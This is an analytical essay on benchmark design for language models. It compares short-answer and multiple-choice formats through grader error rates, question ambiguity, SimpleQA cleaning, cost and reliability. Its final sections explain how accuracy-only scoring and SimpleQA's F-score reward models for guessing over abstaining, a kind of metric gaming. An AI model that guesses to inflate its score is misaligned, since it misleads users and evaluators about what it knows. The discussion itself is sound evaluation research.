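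| | People: right | People: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: right | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Grader: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% |

By the human marks, 72.0 percent of the answers were right. The grader accepted 62.1 percent (61.2 plus 0.9), so the measured score was 9.9 points too low. In the formula, $n$ is 10.8/72.0, or 15 percent, and $f$ is 0.9/28.0, or 3.2 percent. The grader and the people agreed on 88.3 percent of the answers, but Scott's pi was only 0.74. The two people agreed with each other much more closely, scoring 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure.

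Blind guessing on a four-option test would instead raise the same 72 percent by 7 points, so in this case the grader distorted the score more than guessing would have.

The same formula covers guessing on multiple choice, so the two formats can be compared directly. In the know-or-guess model, $n$ is zero because multiple choice marks no right answer wrong, and $f$ is $1/k$ because it accepts one blind guess in $k$. The table applies the error rates above to models with three levels of true accuracy.

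| Source of error | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Score if the truth is 20% | Score if the truth is 72% | Score if the truth is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing among four options | 0% | 25% | 40.0% | 79.0% | 92.5% |
| Grader of Luong and colleagues | 1.5% | 0.4% | 20.0% | 71.0% | 88.7% |
| Grader of Chae and colleagues | 15.0% | 3.2% | 19.6% | 62.1% | 76.8% |
| Language model with the references in Feng and colleagues | 19.8% | 2.7% | 18.2% | 58.5% | 72.5% |

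Guessing mainly inflates the scores of weak models, while false negatives mainly lower those of strong ones. At a true accuracy of 20 percent, even the worst of these graders lowers the score by less than two points, but at 90 percent the legal grader lowers it by 13. Both errors also shrink the measured gap between two models to $1 - n - f$ times the true gap. This factor is 0.75 for four options, 0.82 for the legal grader and 0.98 for the grader of olympiad answers. A good grader therefore preserves much more of the gap than four options do, while a poor one loses much of that advantage.

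The legal figures probably overstate how often a grader errs on a short-answer test, because the legal answers were longer. The official answers average 278 characters and cite sections of law, whereas the reference answers in the medical study average 3.4 words. The grader was also instructed to require sufficiently comprehensive answers, so it may have failed some for omissions that a person would accept. Chae and colleagues found that false negatives occurred mainly where the official answer was brief and the model gave more detail. False positives were rarer, and occurred when a generic answer passed despite leaving out something essential, such as the ministry responsible.

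But length can't be the whole explanation. Feng and colleagues found that a language model given the references wrongly rejected 66 of 624 mostly short factual answers (10.6 percent) and wrongly accepted 5 (0.8 percent), almost the same rates as in the legal benchmark. They had chosen some of these answers from a dataset with known gaps in its references, so these rates aren't typical either. The rates of one or two percent come from benchmarks with carefully chosen questions that each have a single short answer.

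If the error rates are known, the formula can be turned round to recover the true accuracy, much as epidemiologists correct for an imperfect medical test:

$$p = \frac{m - f}{1 - n - f}$$

With the legal benchmark's figures, this gives 72.0 percent. For guessing, it reduces to the chance correction. But $1/k$ is known before the test, while $n$ and $f$ have to be estimated from a hand-marked sample of answers and can differ between models, subjects and writing styles. The legal figures come from GPT-4o's answers alone.

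A grader with the same error rates for every model ranks the models in their true order, because the formula always gives the better model the higher score. The order can change when the error rates differ. Suppose one model tends to add details that the reference lacks, and the grader rejects 15 percent of its right answers but only 5 percent of a terser model's. If the grader accepts 3.2 percent of wrong answers from both, the first model's true accuracy of 72 percent is measured as 62.1 percent, and the second model's 68 percent is measured as 65.6 percent.

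Graders treat some styles of writing differently. In *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*, Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026) gave three open models matched pairs of student-style free-text answers to grade, one in standard English and the other in non-standard English. The most affected model rejected correct answers 5 percentage points more often when the English was non-standard.

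Feng and colleagues show how one-sided grading errors can reverse a conclusion. They had models state their confidence in each answer, then compared these raw figures with versions adjusted to fit past results. They scored both with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), where lower is better. The adjusted confidence scored better by 0.239 when exact match was the grader, but worse by 0.103 when humans marked the same answers. Exact match had marked so many right answers wrong that the adjustment lowered confidence too far. In a system that showed users only answers with at least 80 percent confidence, the adjustment would have hidden 57 more right answers and only 8 more wrong ones out of every 100 answers. On a fresh set of questions the adjusted confidence was again worse, but by only 0.017, which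 could be due to chance.

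## Which questions have only one right answer when no options are shown?

Short-answer tests work best with questions that have only one right answer, because graders tend to reject right answers missing from the reference. These questions take more care to write than multiple-choice questions, where one option only has to be better than the rest. The wording has to rule out every other answer a sensible reader might give, which is hard to do in one sentence.

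### How a question ends up with several answers

The first five problems in the table come from cases Wei and colleagues describe in their account of building SimpleQA. The last example is invented.

| Problem | Question | Answers that fit | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet? | Chicago, or the law firm Sidley & Austin | Ask "in which city" or "at which company" |
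| Several true answers | In what year did the Pacific National Exhibition show John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce? | 2014 and 2015 | Ask for the first year |
| Unstated measure | How far apart are two given cities? | The distance by road or by air | Name the measure |
| Change over time | Who is Meredith's partner in *Grey's Anatomy*? | Depends on the season | Name the season |
| Conflicting sources | When did Richard Nixon retire from the US Naval Reserve? | History.com and Wikipedia give different dates | None, unless one source is clearly wrong |
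| Dependence on options | All of the following are noble gases except: | Anything that is not a noble gas | None |

Numerical answers can also differ in units and rounding. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark of numerical values in Norwegian law, marks an age given in months as wrong, even if it equals the right number of years. The program that grades *PhysMent* (2026), a set of physics problems, failed 35 responses with the right formula over trivial rounding differences. Right answers can also change over time, and *norregel* counts a value from an earlier version of a law as outdated, separately from other wrong answers.

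Vague questions are common in older benchmarks. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) used a small language model to sort 3,824 questions from four benchmarks into clear and underspecified ones. The underspecified share ranged from 15.9 percent in TriviaQA to 53.4 percent in FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts. These shares are rough, because the model sorted only about 74 percent of the test questions correctly. Questions about pictures may be ambiguous more often. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 59 percent of the questions in one such benchmark and 47 percent in another were ambiguous. One of them asks how big a plant can become, which could mean its height or its diameter.

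One question that Huang and colleagues' model flagged asks who wrote the piece known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes the Bride". The reference answer is Mendelssohn, but these are two different pieces. Wagner wrote the second, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave his name as its answer.

To find out how much vagueness lowers scores, the researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite the underspecified questions, and each model then answered the other's versions. Scores for word overlap with the reference answer rose by 8 to 20 points in seven of eight comparisons and fell by 1.6 points in the other. The rewriting models could see the reference answers and may have steered the wording towards them, so these gains are upper limits on the effect of vagueness.

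### SimpleQA's writing rules

OpenAI gave SimpleQA's question writers rules meant to prevent these faults. A question had to specify the kind of answer required, so "when" became "what year" or "what date". The answer also had to stay the same over time, so questions about television, films, video games and sport usually named a point in time, though writers could not just add "as of 2023", which Wei and colleagues considered contrived. Every answer needed a supporting web page and had to be available by the end of 2023, so that models trained on data up to that date would not be at a disadvantage.

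ChatGPT then checked the draft questions for missing units, answers that could change and multiple possible answers, and OpenAI returned the questions it flagged to their writers. A second person answered each question without seeing the recorded answer and judged whether the question had a single, indisputable answer that would not change. OpenAI kept a question only if both people gave the same answer and their sources came from at least two websites.

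Such checks can remove a large share of the drafts. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean counterpart, collected 1,501 questions and discarded 338 after comparing annotators' work across crowdsourcing platforms.

To estimate how many faults remained in SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the finished questions. The grader rejected 15 right answers by mistake, and another 41 answers did not match the recorded reference. Seven of those 41 were incomplete, such as a year where the question also asked for the month, and six contradicted the source the person cited. The other 28 exposed real problems with the data, most often ambiguity, conflicting sources or a second right answer. Wei and colleagues therefore put the error rate at around 3 percent.

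The true rate is probably higher. If a question has two right answers, this check finds the fault only when the third person gives the unrecorded one. All three people may also have relied on the same mistaken page, since Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. The estimate also assumes the grader never accepted a wrong answer.

A 3 percent error rate makes little difference to a model that fails most of the questions, but it would limit a model that knew every answer to a score of about 97 percent. Nusrat (2026) found that faulty questions affected the top scores in *MedPhysBench*, a benchmark of radiation calculations that hospital physicists do. Before testing any models, Nusrat checked the questions with a second program that solved each one from its printed text. This exposed five prompts that allowed more than one defensible method, which Nusrat rewrote. But both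 programs followed the same written specification, so the check could not reveal mistakes in the specification. The four best models scored between 99.3 and 100 percent, with nine answers marked wrong in total. Four of those nine followed the official guideline on radiation shielding, on points that the questions had misstated or left open.

### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, produced a cleaned version of SimpleQA at Google with fewer than a quarter of the original questions. Most of the questions they removed were not ambiguous:

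| Reason for removal | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Shares a source page with another question | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Closely resembles another question in meaning | 224 | 2,871 |
| Closely resembles another question in wording | 207 | 2,664 |
| Source website restricts AI companies' use of its content | 809 | 1,855 |
| Topic or type of answer is overrepresented | 637 | 1,218 |
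| Ambiguous, or sources conflict (answers other than numbers) | 101 | 1,117 |
| Sources conflict (numbers) | 44 | 1,073 |
| All the leading models answer it correctly | 73 | 1,000 |

Ambiguity and conflicting sources account for 145 of the 3,326 removals, or 4 percent, while repetition accounts for far more. For example, SimpleQA contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, so it partly measured knowledge of one narrow subject.

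The 145 questions were 12 percent of the 1,218 that had reached that stage, about four times the error rate that Wei and colleagues estimated, but the two figures are hard to compare. When Haas and colleagues had to choose which of several questions to keep, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. Models are especially likely to be marked wrong when the reference answer is faulty, so the earlier steps probably raised the share of faulty questions. On the other hand, the 12 percent leaves out questions that the researchers kept after correcting their faulty answers.

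The cleaning raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score from 54.0 to 56.5. F1 here is the harmonic mean, a kind of average, of a model's accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on the questions it attempts, not the word-overlap measure called token F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempts nearly every question, so its F1 score is almost the same as its accuracy on all questions.

Models with web search answer nearly all of the 1,000 remaining questions correctly, which suggests that few are still unanswerable. However, Haas and colleagues had used models with web search to look for conflicting sources, so they had already removed many of the questions that such a model would have answered incorrectly.

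### How close is close enough?

SimpleQA's original grader had to reject a number unless it was correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. According to the reference, 2,111,578 people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018. One model answered 2,111,532, which differs by 46 visitors, and the grader marked it wrong. Haas and colleagues replaced the general instruction with a range written into each reference answer, following these rules for 201 numerical answers:

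| Kind of number | Accepted deviation | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50, and quantities that are exact by nature | None | 89 |
| Medium-sized quantities, generally 51 to 10,000 | About 1 percent | 84 |
| Very large quantities, generally above 10,000 | About 5 percent | 12 |
| Codes, identifiers and faulty data | No range assigned | 16 |

The castle answer is now accepted because the range runs from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. The researchers did not use the percentages where they made no sense. For the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, a margin of one percent would allow an error of about 36 kilometres in either direction, so they chose a range that spans only about 5 kilometres in total.

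Adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score on the same 1,073 questions from 56.5 to 58.4, equivalent to about 20 answers. Removing the 73 easiest questions then lowered the score to 55.6, close to the model's 55.1 on the original SimpleQA. The two totals are similar even though clarifying the questions made them easier and removing the easiest ones made the set harder.

Wider ranges also make lucky guesses more likely, but the effect here is small. A model that knew only the rough size of each of the 96 answers with a range of 1 or 5 percent, for example that a number lies between 100 and 1,000, would get about one right by luck. If it could narrow each number to a span such as 100 to 150, it would get about seven. Both figures are well below the 20 or so answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro gained, so most of the gain probably came from answers that deserved credit.

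A tolerance that is harmless for visitor numbers can hide a mistake in a calculation. In one of Nusrat's examples, omitting a standard distance correction changes the amount of radiation the machine should deliver by 3 percent. The grader allows 1 percent for such questions, so it catches the mistake. Benchmarks that ask models to read values off charts usually allow 5 percent, according to *ChartAgent* (2025), and that tolerance would miss it. Nusrat therefore set a separate tolerance for each type of calculation, between 0.5 and 2 percent.

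Raman and colleagues' program rounds the reference answer to the precision that the model reports and then checks for equality, instead of allowing a fixed percentage of error. If the reference is 2.718, then 2.7 and 2.72 pass and 2.71 fails. This avoids marking a model wrong for sensible rounding, but an answer with fewer digits can be further from the reference and still pass.

### What conversion throws away

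Reusing a multiple-choice benchmark without its options takes less work than writing new questions, but many of the questions have to be dropped. Chandak and colleagues report dropping more than half. Their human readers accepted 62 percent of a sample of 800 MMLU-Pro questions that had passed screening by DeepSeek v3. If that rate held for all 5,500 that had passed, about 3,400 would remain, or 28 percent of the original benchmark. This estimate is probably a little low, because the sample was balanced across subjects and so gave more weight to those where questions often fail.

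Some subjects lost more questions than others. Questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering often have a numerical answer and make sense without options. A legal question may ask which of four arguments is the strongest, and it has no definite answer without the list. The converted benchmark therefore has a larger share of science questions, and its score can't be compared directly with the score on the full multiple-choice version. A fair comparison has to use the surviving questions in both formats.

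Raman and colleagues filtered questions with two text rules. One removed questions containing phrases such as "which of the following", and the other removed those that did not end in a full stop or question mark, since these were usually unfinished sentences for the options to complete. The rules kept 7,130 of the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro, or 59 percent. They kept about 63 percent of the questions in a collection of multiple-choice sets that Myrzakhan and colleagues had already screened.

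Text rules like these delete "Which of the following planets is the largest?", although it could be reworded as "Which planet is the largest?" They also keep some questions that nobody can grade properly without the options. In an example from Raman and colleagues, the question is whether a state court should look to federal or state law. Two of the options begin with "State law" and differ only in the reason they give, so the answer "state law" could match either. The researchers therefore added a third step and scored free answers only where their grading program could read the reference answer.

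Other groups use a language model to sort the questions because it can take their meaning into account. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) includes a prompt telling the model to reject questions that ask which option "best describes" something, since the best description depends on the other options. In *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026), GPT-5.2 screened 4,958 Arabic medical questions, with instructions to drop those that ask for the one false statement and those whose options refer to one another, and to mark borderline cases for a later decision.

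### Lists of accepted answers

Strict rules make questions easy to grade but limit what a test can cover. A question about why an empire fell, or which treatment suits a patient with two illnesses, would break the rule that each question must have a single indisputable answer. About 82 percent of SimpleQA's answers are dates, people, numbers or places. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether a model that does well on such questions also gets its facts right in long responses.

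When a question has more than one correct answer, Chandak and colleagues recommend recording several reference answers and having the grader accept a response that matches any of them. Ran and colleagues did this for some of their environmental calculations, where a result can be positive or negative depending on the convention. This works well when the alternatives are few and known in advance.

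Complete lists of accepted answers are much harder to write for general-knowledge questions. AmbigQA, released in 2020, adds several plausible answers to questions from an earlier benchmark. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that more than half of those questions were found to be ambiguous. To build a reliable set of 100 ambiguous questions, *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) took 96 from AmbigQA and had to check the lists by hand. Some lists lacked a valid reading of the question, others included an unsupported reading or a false answer, and some questions marked as ambiguous had only one answer as worded.

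Feng and colleagues found similar faults when they audited the reference lists for 52 questions from three widely used benchmarks. They judged 38 of the lists acceptable and 11 partly wrong, and could not settle the other three. Four of the questions were ambiguous. Lists can also become outdated, so someone has to maintain them.

Each accepted answer also makes a lucky guess more likely. If ten years seem equally plausible for the exhibition of Lennon's car, a guesser has a 10 percent chance of being right when only 2014 is accepted and a 20 percent chance when 2015 is accepted too. Asking for the first year the car was shown brings the chance back to 10 percent and removes the need for a list. Rewording is therefore better when possible, and a list is useful when the question should stay open, for example when it asks for any gene-editing tool. Neither works for a question about why something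 happened, because its right answers are too varied to list. Such questions need a grader that can judge an explanation, and they are outside what a short-answer test can measure.

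## Is the open format slower and more expensive to run?

The open format is far slower and more expensive than multiple choice only when the model answers the multiple-choice test with a single letter, without reasoning. Most tests of current models let them reason first, and generating the response then accounts for most of the cost in both formats. The open format adds a call to a grader, but removing the options can also shorten the response enough to offset the cost of that call.

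### The price of one answer

Companies that host models charge by the token, with a higher rate for text the model writes than for text it reads. The cost of one graded answer is

$$C = r_{\text{in}}\,n_{\text{in}} + r_{\text{out}}\,n_{\text{out}} + G$$

where $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of tokens read and written, $r_{\text{in}}$ and $r_{\text{out}}$ are the rates, and $G$ is the cost of grading. For multiple choice $G$ is practically zero, because a short program compares two letters. For a short answer, $G$ covers the tokens that the grader reads and writes.

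The cheapest test has the model write nothing. A language model gives every token a probability of coming next, so the tester can end the prompt with "Answer:" and take whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examines whether to end such prompts with a space. The next token is a bare letter if the prompt ends with a space, and otherwise a single token that combines a space and a letter.

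*MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning about fables, compared scoring answers by token probabilities with taking the first token the model generates. On 100 questions, neither method had a significant advantage for Llama 3.3 or GPT-4o. Scoring by probabilities requires access to them. OpenAI's interface gave the probabilities of GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, but Nananukul and Kejriwal could not get any for the closed models in their medical study.

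The table compares this method with two methods that include reasoning. The token counts are invented but plausible, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. The grader reads 300 tokens and writes 100, and its tokens are priced the same as those of the model under test.

| Test | Tokens read | Tokens written | Grading | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, letter taken from probabilities | 200 | 1 | 0 | 205 |
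| Multiple choice with reasoning | 200 | 800 | 0 | 4,200 |
| Short answer with equally long reasoning | 140 | 800 | 800 | 4,940 |
| Short answer with reasoning a fifth shorter | 140 | 640 | 800 | 4,140 |

The open format costs at least 20 times as much as multiple choice answered with a single letter. Compared with multiple choice with reasoning, it costs 18 percent more if the responses are equally long and slightly less if they are a fifth shorter. A grader at a tenth of the price would lower the cost in the third row to 4,220, almost the same as multiple choice with reasoning.

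Running time follows the same pattern because a model writes one token at a time. The single letter takes one step, while 800 tokens of reasoning take 800 steps. Grading adds about 100 steps after the response, but a tester can grade many responses at once.

Single-letter answers are still useful for very large studies, such as Fei and colleagues' analysis of wrong options, which needed about six million answers. But they can't measure how well a reasoning model performs when it is allowed to reason.

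### A cost study of 17 models

Chandak and colleagues added up the cost of running 17 models on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro in both formats. The open format cost no more than multiple choice with DeepSeek v3 as the matcher, and less with the smaller Llama 4 Scout, which agreed best with the human graders.

On both benchmarks, each of the 17 models wrote more, on average, when it could see the options. Chandak and colleagues explain that models usually start by solving the question as if it were open. If the result isn't among the options, they try again or go through the options one by one. The nitrogen question described earlier, which is the example they print, shows a mild form of this: Gemma 3 27B only added a step to choose the nearest option. The difference in length is well supported, but the explanation is based on reading responses, not on an experiment.

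Grading stayed cheap because the matcher received only the final answer, which the models put between markers, so long reasoning did not make grading more expensive. Matching two answers is also easier than solving the question, so grading should become a smaller part of the total cost as models reason at greater length.

### The medical token counts

The medical study seems to show a much larger saving. Its 12 main models used 80.5 million tokens on 3,076 questions with options and 21.4 million on 2,576 questions without them. That is about 2,180 tokens per answer with options and 690 without, but the two figures are not comparable, for several reasons:

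- The multiple-choice total includes the 500 PubMedQA questions, each of which is about a research abstract that can lengthen the prompt. The other total leaves them out.
- Qwen 3.5 9B ran in its reasoning mode on the multiple-choice questions, where it used 17.6 million tokens. It used 1.4 million without options, which suggests that the mode was off. Leaving this model out changes the averages to about 1,860 and 710.
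- Both totals count the prompt as well as the response. GPT-5.6 Luna cost \$1.79 per million tokens with options and \$3.02 without. Since written tokens cost more, prompts probably made up a larger share of the multiple-choice total.
- Neither total includes grading.

Some of the saving also came from models that barely reasoned. Without options, MedGemma 27B used about 180 tokens per question, including the prompt. The questions average 82 words, so its replies can't have been longer than a few dozen words. Such short replies cost less but, as noted earlier, may also have lowered the model's accuracy.

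Open answers were cheaper to generate but more expensive once graded. Generating an answer cost about 0.16 cents with options and 0.06 cents without. Nananukul and Kejriwal report that their grader, Claude Sonnet 5, cost about \$105 in total to judge both the free answers and the models' attempts to reconstruct hidden questions. Spread evenly over both tasks and all 14 models in the study, that is about 0.15 cents per verdict. A graded free answer therefore cost about 0.21 cents, a quarter more than a multiple-choice answer.

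This estimate is rough, because judging a three-word answer may have cost less than judging a whole question. The open format would have been cheaper if judging each answer cost less than about 0.10 cents. But MedGemma 27B, which ran through a different provider, made up a third of the multiple-choice cost. Without it, a multiple-choice answer cost only 0.12 cents.

The choice of grader explains much of the difference from Chandak and colleagues' results. The grader here, Claude Sonnet 5, is expensive compared with most of the models it graded. Llama 3.1 8B produced all 2,576 of its free answers for about two cents, and grading them cost about four dollars. A small open matcher would have cut the grading cost sharply.

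### Marking by hand, and writing the options

Before language models could grade open answers, people had to, which was slow. Each of the two annotators in Chandak and colleagues' study needed about 30 hours to grade 1,600 answers, or more than a minute per answer. Grading all 17 models on the 619 questions that passed the study's checks would mean marking 10,523 answers. At one minute each, that is 175 hours, or more than four weeks of full-time work, and twice that if two people grade every answer. Each new model would add another ten hours. At the medical study's rate, a language model would grade the same answers for under \$20.

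Very short answers from people who took the same course are quicker to mark. In *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions*, a Dutch study of medical students, teachers needed about two minutes per question to review an entire cohort's answers. Many students probably wrote the same few words, so a teacher could mark each distinct answer only once.

High-stakes exams take more care to mark. *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions* (Mee, Pandian and colleagues, 2023) describes the marking of short answers on an American internal medicine exam. Three physicians first discarded questions that were ambiguous without answer options and wrote marking rules for the rest. Two nurse practitioners and two physician assistants then marked the responses independently, and the physicians decided every case where the four disagreed. Researchers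 later trained an automated system on a sample of these marks, and its agreement with the human scores averaged 0.98.

Multiple choice also takes work, but earlier, in writing the questions. *AAPM WGTEACH Report 366*, a guide to teaching medical physics, notes that good multiple-choice questions take instructors longer to write. Testers do that work once, whereas they have to mark open answers for every model. Chandak and colleagues suspect that writing specific questions with a single answer may even be easier than writing better distractors.

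### When the grader changes

A language model may grade the same answer differently each time, while a program that compares letters always gives the same result. Ran and colleagues call grading by language model non-deterministic and impossible to reproduce. Testers can limit the variation by running the grader at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token, as Chandak and colleagues and the medical study did. Small numerical differences between servers can still occasionally change a verdict.

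Such random flips have little effect on the total score. Suppose a second grading run changes the verdict on 1 percent of 619 answers, or about six, and each change is equally likely to raise or lower the score. The score then typically moves by 0.4 percentage points. For a model that scores 80 percent, the standard error from having only 619 questions is 1.6 points, about four times as large.

Replacing the grader can do more damage, because it can shift every score in the same direction. If the old grader rejects 2 percent of right answers and the new one rejects 5 percent, a model with a true accuracy of 80 percent loses 2.4 points without having changed. Testers who use a hosted model as the grader may not know it has been replaced. Nananukul and Kejriwal warn that providers update or withdraw hosted models without notice, so they recorded the time and exact model name for every request.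 They also published the stored responses and verdicts, which they treat as the reproducible record of the study, rather than a fresh run.

If a grader disappears, the cheapest remedy is to have its successor mark the stored responses, which avoids paying to run the tested models again. Another is to grade with an open model, since anyone can keep a copy of its weights and run the same version years later. This used to be impractical because only hosted models could grade well enough, but Chandak and colleagues found that small open models now can. The rankings from three different matchers did not differ significantly but weren't identical, so the researchers recommend that everyone who uses a benchmark use the same matcher.

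For calculations, testers can avoid the grading model by having the tested models write programs and then running them, as Ran and colleagues did. Across all 436 of their problems, prose answers took about 1.5 times as many tokens as programs, and on three difficult problems the written derivation exceeded the output limit. The longest problem, which had 11 parts, needed fewer than 40 lines of code. The method works only for answers that a program can check, such as numbers.

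### What a minute of testing tells the examiner

Exam researchers have long asked how much they can learn about a candidate in a given amount of testing time. Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer (1993), in *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items*, analysed the Advanced Placement exams in chemistry and American history, which American school students take for college credit. Each exam had a multiple-choice section and a written section, and the written section added little information beyond the multiple-choice section.

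*Should essays and other "open-ended"-type questions retain a place* (Hift, 2014), a review of research on medical exams, reports that one essay gave examiners as much information as four to eight multiple-choice questions. However, a candidate of average ability needed about 20 times as long to provide the same information through essays. A 75-minute multiple-choice test was as reliable as three hours of written answers, which cost 300 times as much to mark.

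These results are about essays and long problems, and they carry over poorly to answers of a few words. Mee and colleagues tested short answers directly by giving medical students matched questions in both formats, assigned at random so that no student saw the same question twice. The short-answer questions distinguished slightly better between strong and weak students, but each took about 22 seconds longer. Students could answer 28 percent more multiple-choice questions in the same time, which more than made up for the small difference in how well each question distinguished between them.

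The Dutch study points the other way. It measured reliability, the consistency of a test's results, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In one course the short answers scored 0.74 and the multiple-choice questions 0.57, and in the other course the figures were 0.87 and 0.83. A standard formula from test theory, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the factor $k$ by which a test must grow to raise its reliability from $\rho$ to $\rho'$:

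$$k = \frac{\rho'(1 - \rho)}{\rho(1 - \rho')}$$

By this formula, the multiple-choice tests would have needed 2.1 and 1.4 times as many questions to match the short answers, but the American students' time would have allowed only 1.28 times as many. The two exams differ too much for an exact comparison, and the Dutch one did not count towards the students' grades. Still, short answers seem roughly as informative per minute as multiple choice, while essays are far less so.

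Testing AI models is limited by money and computing time rather than the candidate's patience. As calculated in the section on blind guessing, separating two models that know 80 and 90 percent of the answers takes about 134 four-option questions, or 96 questions with no guessing. With an accurate grader, each short-answer question could therefore cost up to 1.4 times as much as a multiple-choice question and still provide the same evidence for the same money.

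## Does a short-answer test stop models from guessing?

A short-answer test makes guesses fail more often, but it doesn't remove the advantage of guessing. When accuracy is the only score, a wrong answer and an abstention (such as "I don't know") both score 0. So a model that doesn't know the answer scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining, even if its guesses are rarely right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that on any test with simple right-or-wrong marking, including a short-answer test, an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. As an example, they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of the first author, Adam Kalai, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right,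 so guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining, which scores zero.

They also looked at how ten popular benchmarks grade abstentions. Nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". These included multiple-choice tests, such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, but also tests with open answers, such as MATH. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate responses from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that an abstention may score lower than a fair response that contains made-up facts.

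### Charging for wrong answers

A test can make abstaining worthwhile by deducting $p$ points for each wrong answer. If a model has a chance $q$ of being right, its expected score for answering is $q - (1 - q)p$, which is above zero only when

$$q > \frac{p}{1 + p}$$

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, answering raises a model's expected score only if its confidence is above 50 percent. A penalty of 3 points raises the threshold to 75 percent, and a penalty of 9 points raises it to 90 percent.

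Kalai and colleagues suggest choosing a confidence threshold $t$, setting the penalty for a wrong answer to $t/(1 - t)$, and stating both in the prompt. (They give the penalty for a 75 percent threshold as 2 points, but their formula gives 3.) If the prompt doesn't state the threshold, a bold model will do best under a small penalty and a cautious one under a large penalty. If it does, a single model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains. Testers can check whether a model adjusts by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the error rates.

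This reasoning holds only if a model can judge its own chance of being right. When Wei and colleagues asked OpenAI models to state their confidence in their SimpleQA answers, the answers given with higher confidence were more often right, but the models consistently overstated their chance of being right. An overconfident model answers too often under any penalty. Repeating the question gave a better estimate. When they asked each question 100 times, the share of o1-preview's attempts that produced its most common answer roughly matched the chance that this answer was right.

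### SimpleQA's three grades

SimpleQA's grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A correct response contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. An incorrect response contradicts the reference answer, and a response that does neither counts as not attempted.

The benchmark's F-score, the same measure as the F1 score in SimpleQA Verified, combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the attempted ones. With $c$ correct responses, $i$ incorrect ones and $n$ not attempted, it works out as

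$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n}$$

A wrong answer lowers the F-score more than an abstention does, because it adds twice as much to the denominator. A model that attempts every question and gets 30 percent right has an F-score of 30 percent. A model that is right on 80 percent of its attempts reaches about the same score with only 19 percent of all questions right.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the F-score, which Kalai had pointed out to them. A model that is at least 50 percent sure of an answer always raises its expected score by giving it, however harmful a wrong answer might be in practice. The formula in fact rewards guesses at much lower confidence. Let $D$ be the denominator before the next question. Abstaining on that question gives an F-score of $2c/(D + 1)$, and answering it gives an expected score of $2(c + q)/(D + 2)$. Answering is better whenever

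$$q > \frac{c}{D + 1}$$

and the right-hand side is half the F-score that the model would have if it abstained. The threshold therefore never exceeds 50 percent, and for a model with an F-score of 35 percent it is only 17.5 percent.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 35 percent of the questions in SimpleQA in 2024. If it had guessed on all of those and got one in five right, its F-score would have risen from 35.0 to 35.9 percent, and its wrong answers from 36.1 to 64.1 percent of all questions.

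### How a penalty reorders the 2024 results

Wei and colleagues say that a fixed penalty for wrong answers avoids this loophole, although the size of the penalty is somewhat arbitrary. They published the shares of right and wrong answers, so the score under any penalty is easy to calculate. The last two columns of the table give these scores in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
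|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 44.8 | −5.4 | −390.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4 | −22.6 | −509.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0 | −7.2 | −296.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | 9.2 | −13.6 | −168.0 |

GPT-4o gave 9.3 more right answers per 100 questions than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also 24.7 more wrong ones. GPT-4o scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 9.3/24.7, or about 0.38 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher if it is above that. A penalty of 0.38 corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 27 percent, so someone who wants answers only when they are more likely right than wrong would do better with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

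High penalties for wrong answers mostly reward models for not answering. With a penalty of 9, Claude 3 Sonnet comes first in the table because it abstained on three quarters of the questions, even though it got fewer than 6 percent right. A program that always responded "I don't know" would score 0 and beat all four models at either penalty. Penalized scores therefore need to appear alongside plain accuracy.

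### How often recent models guess

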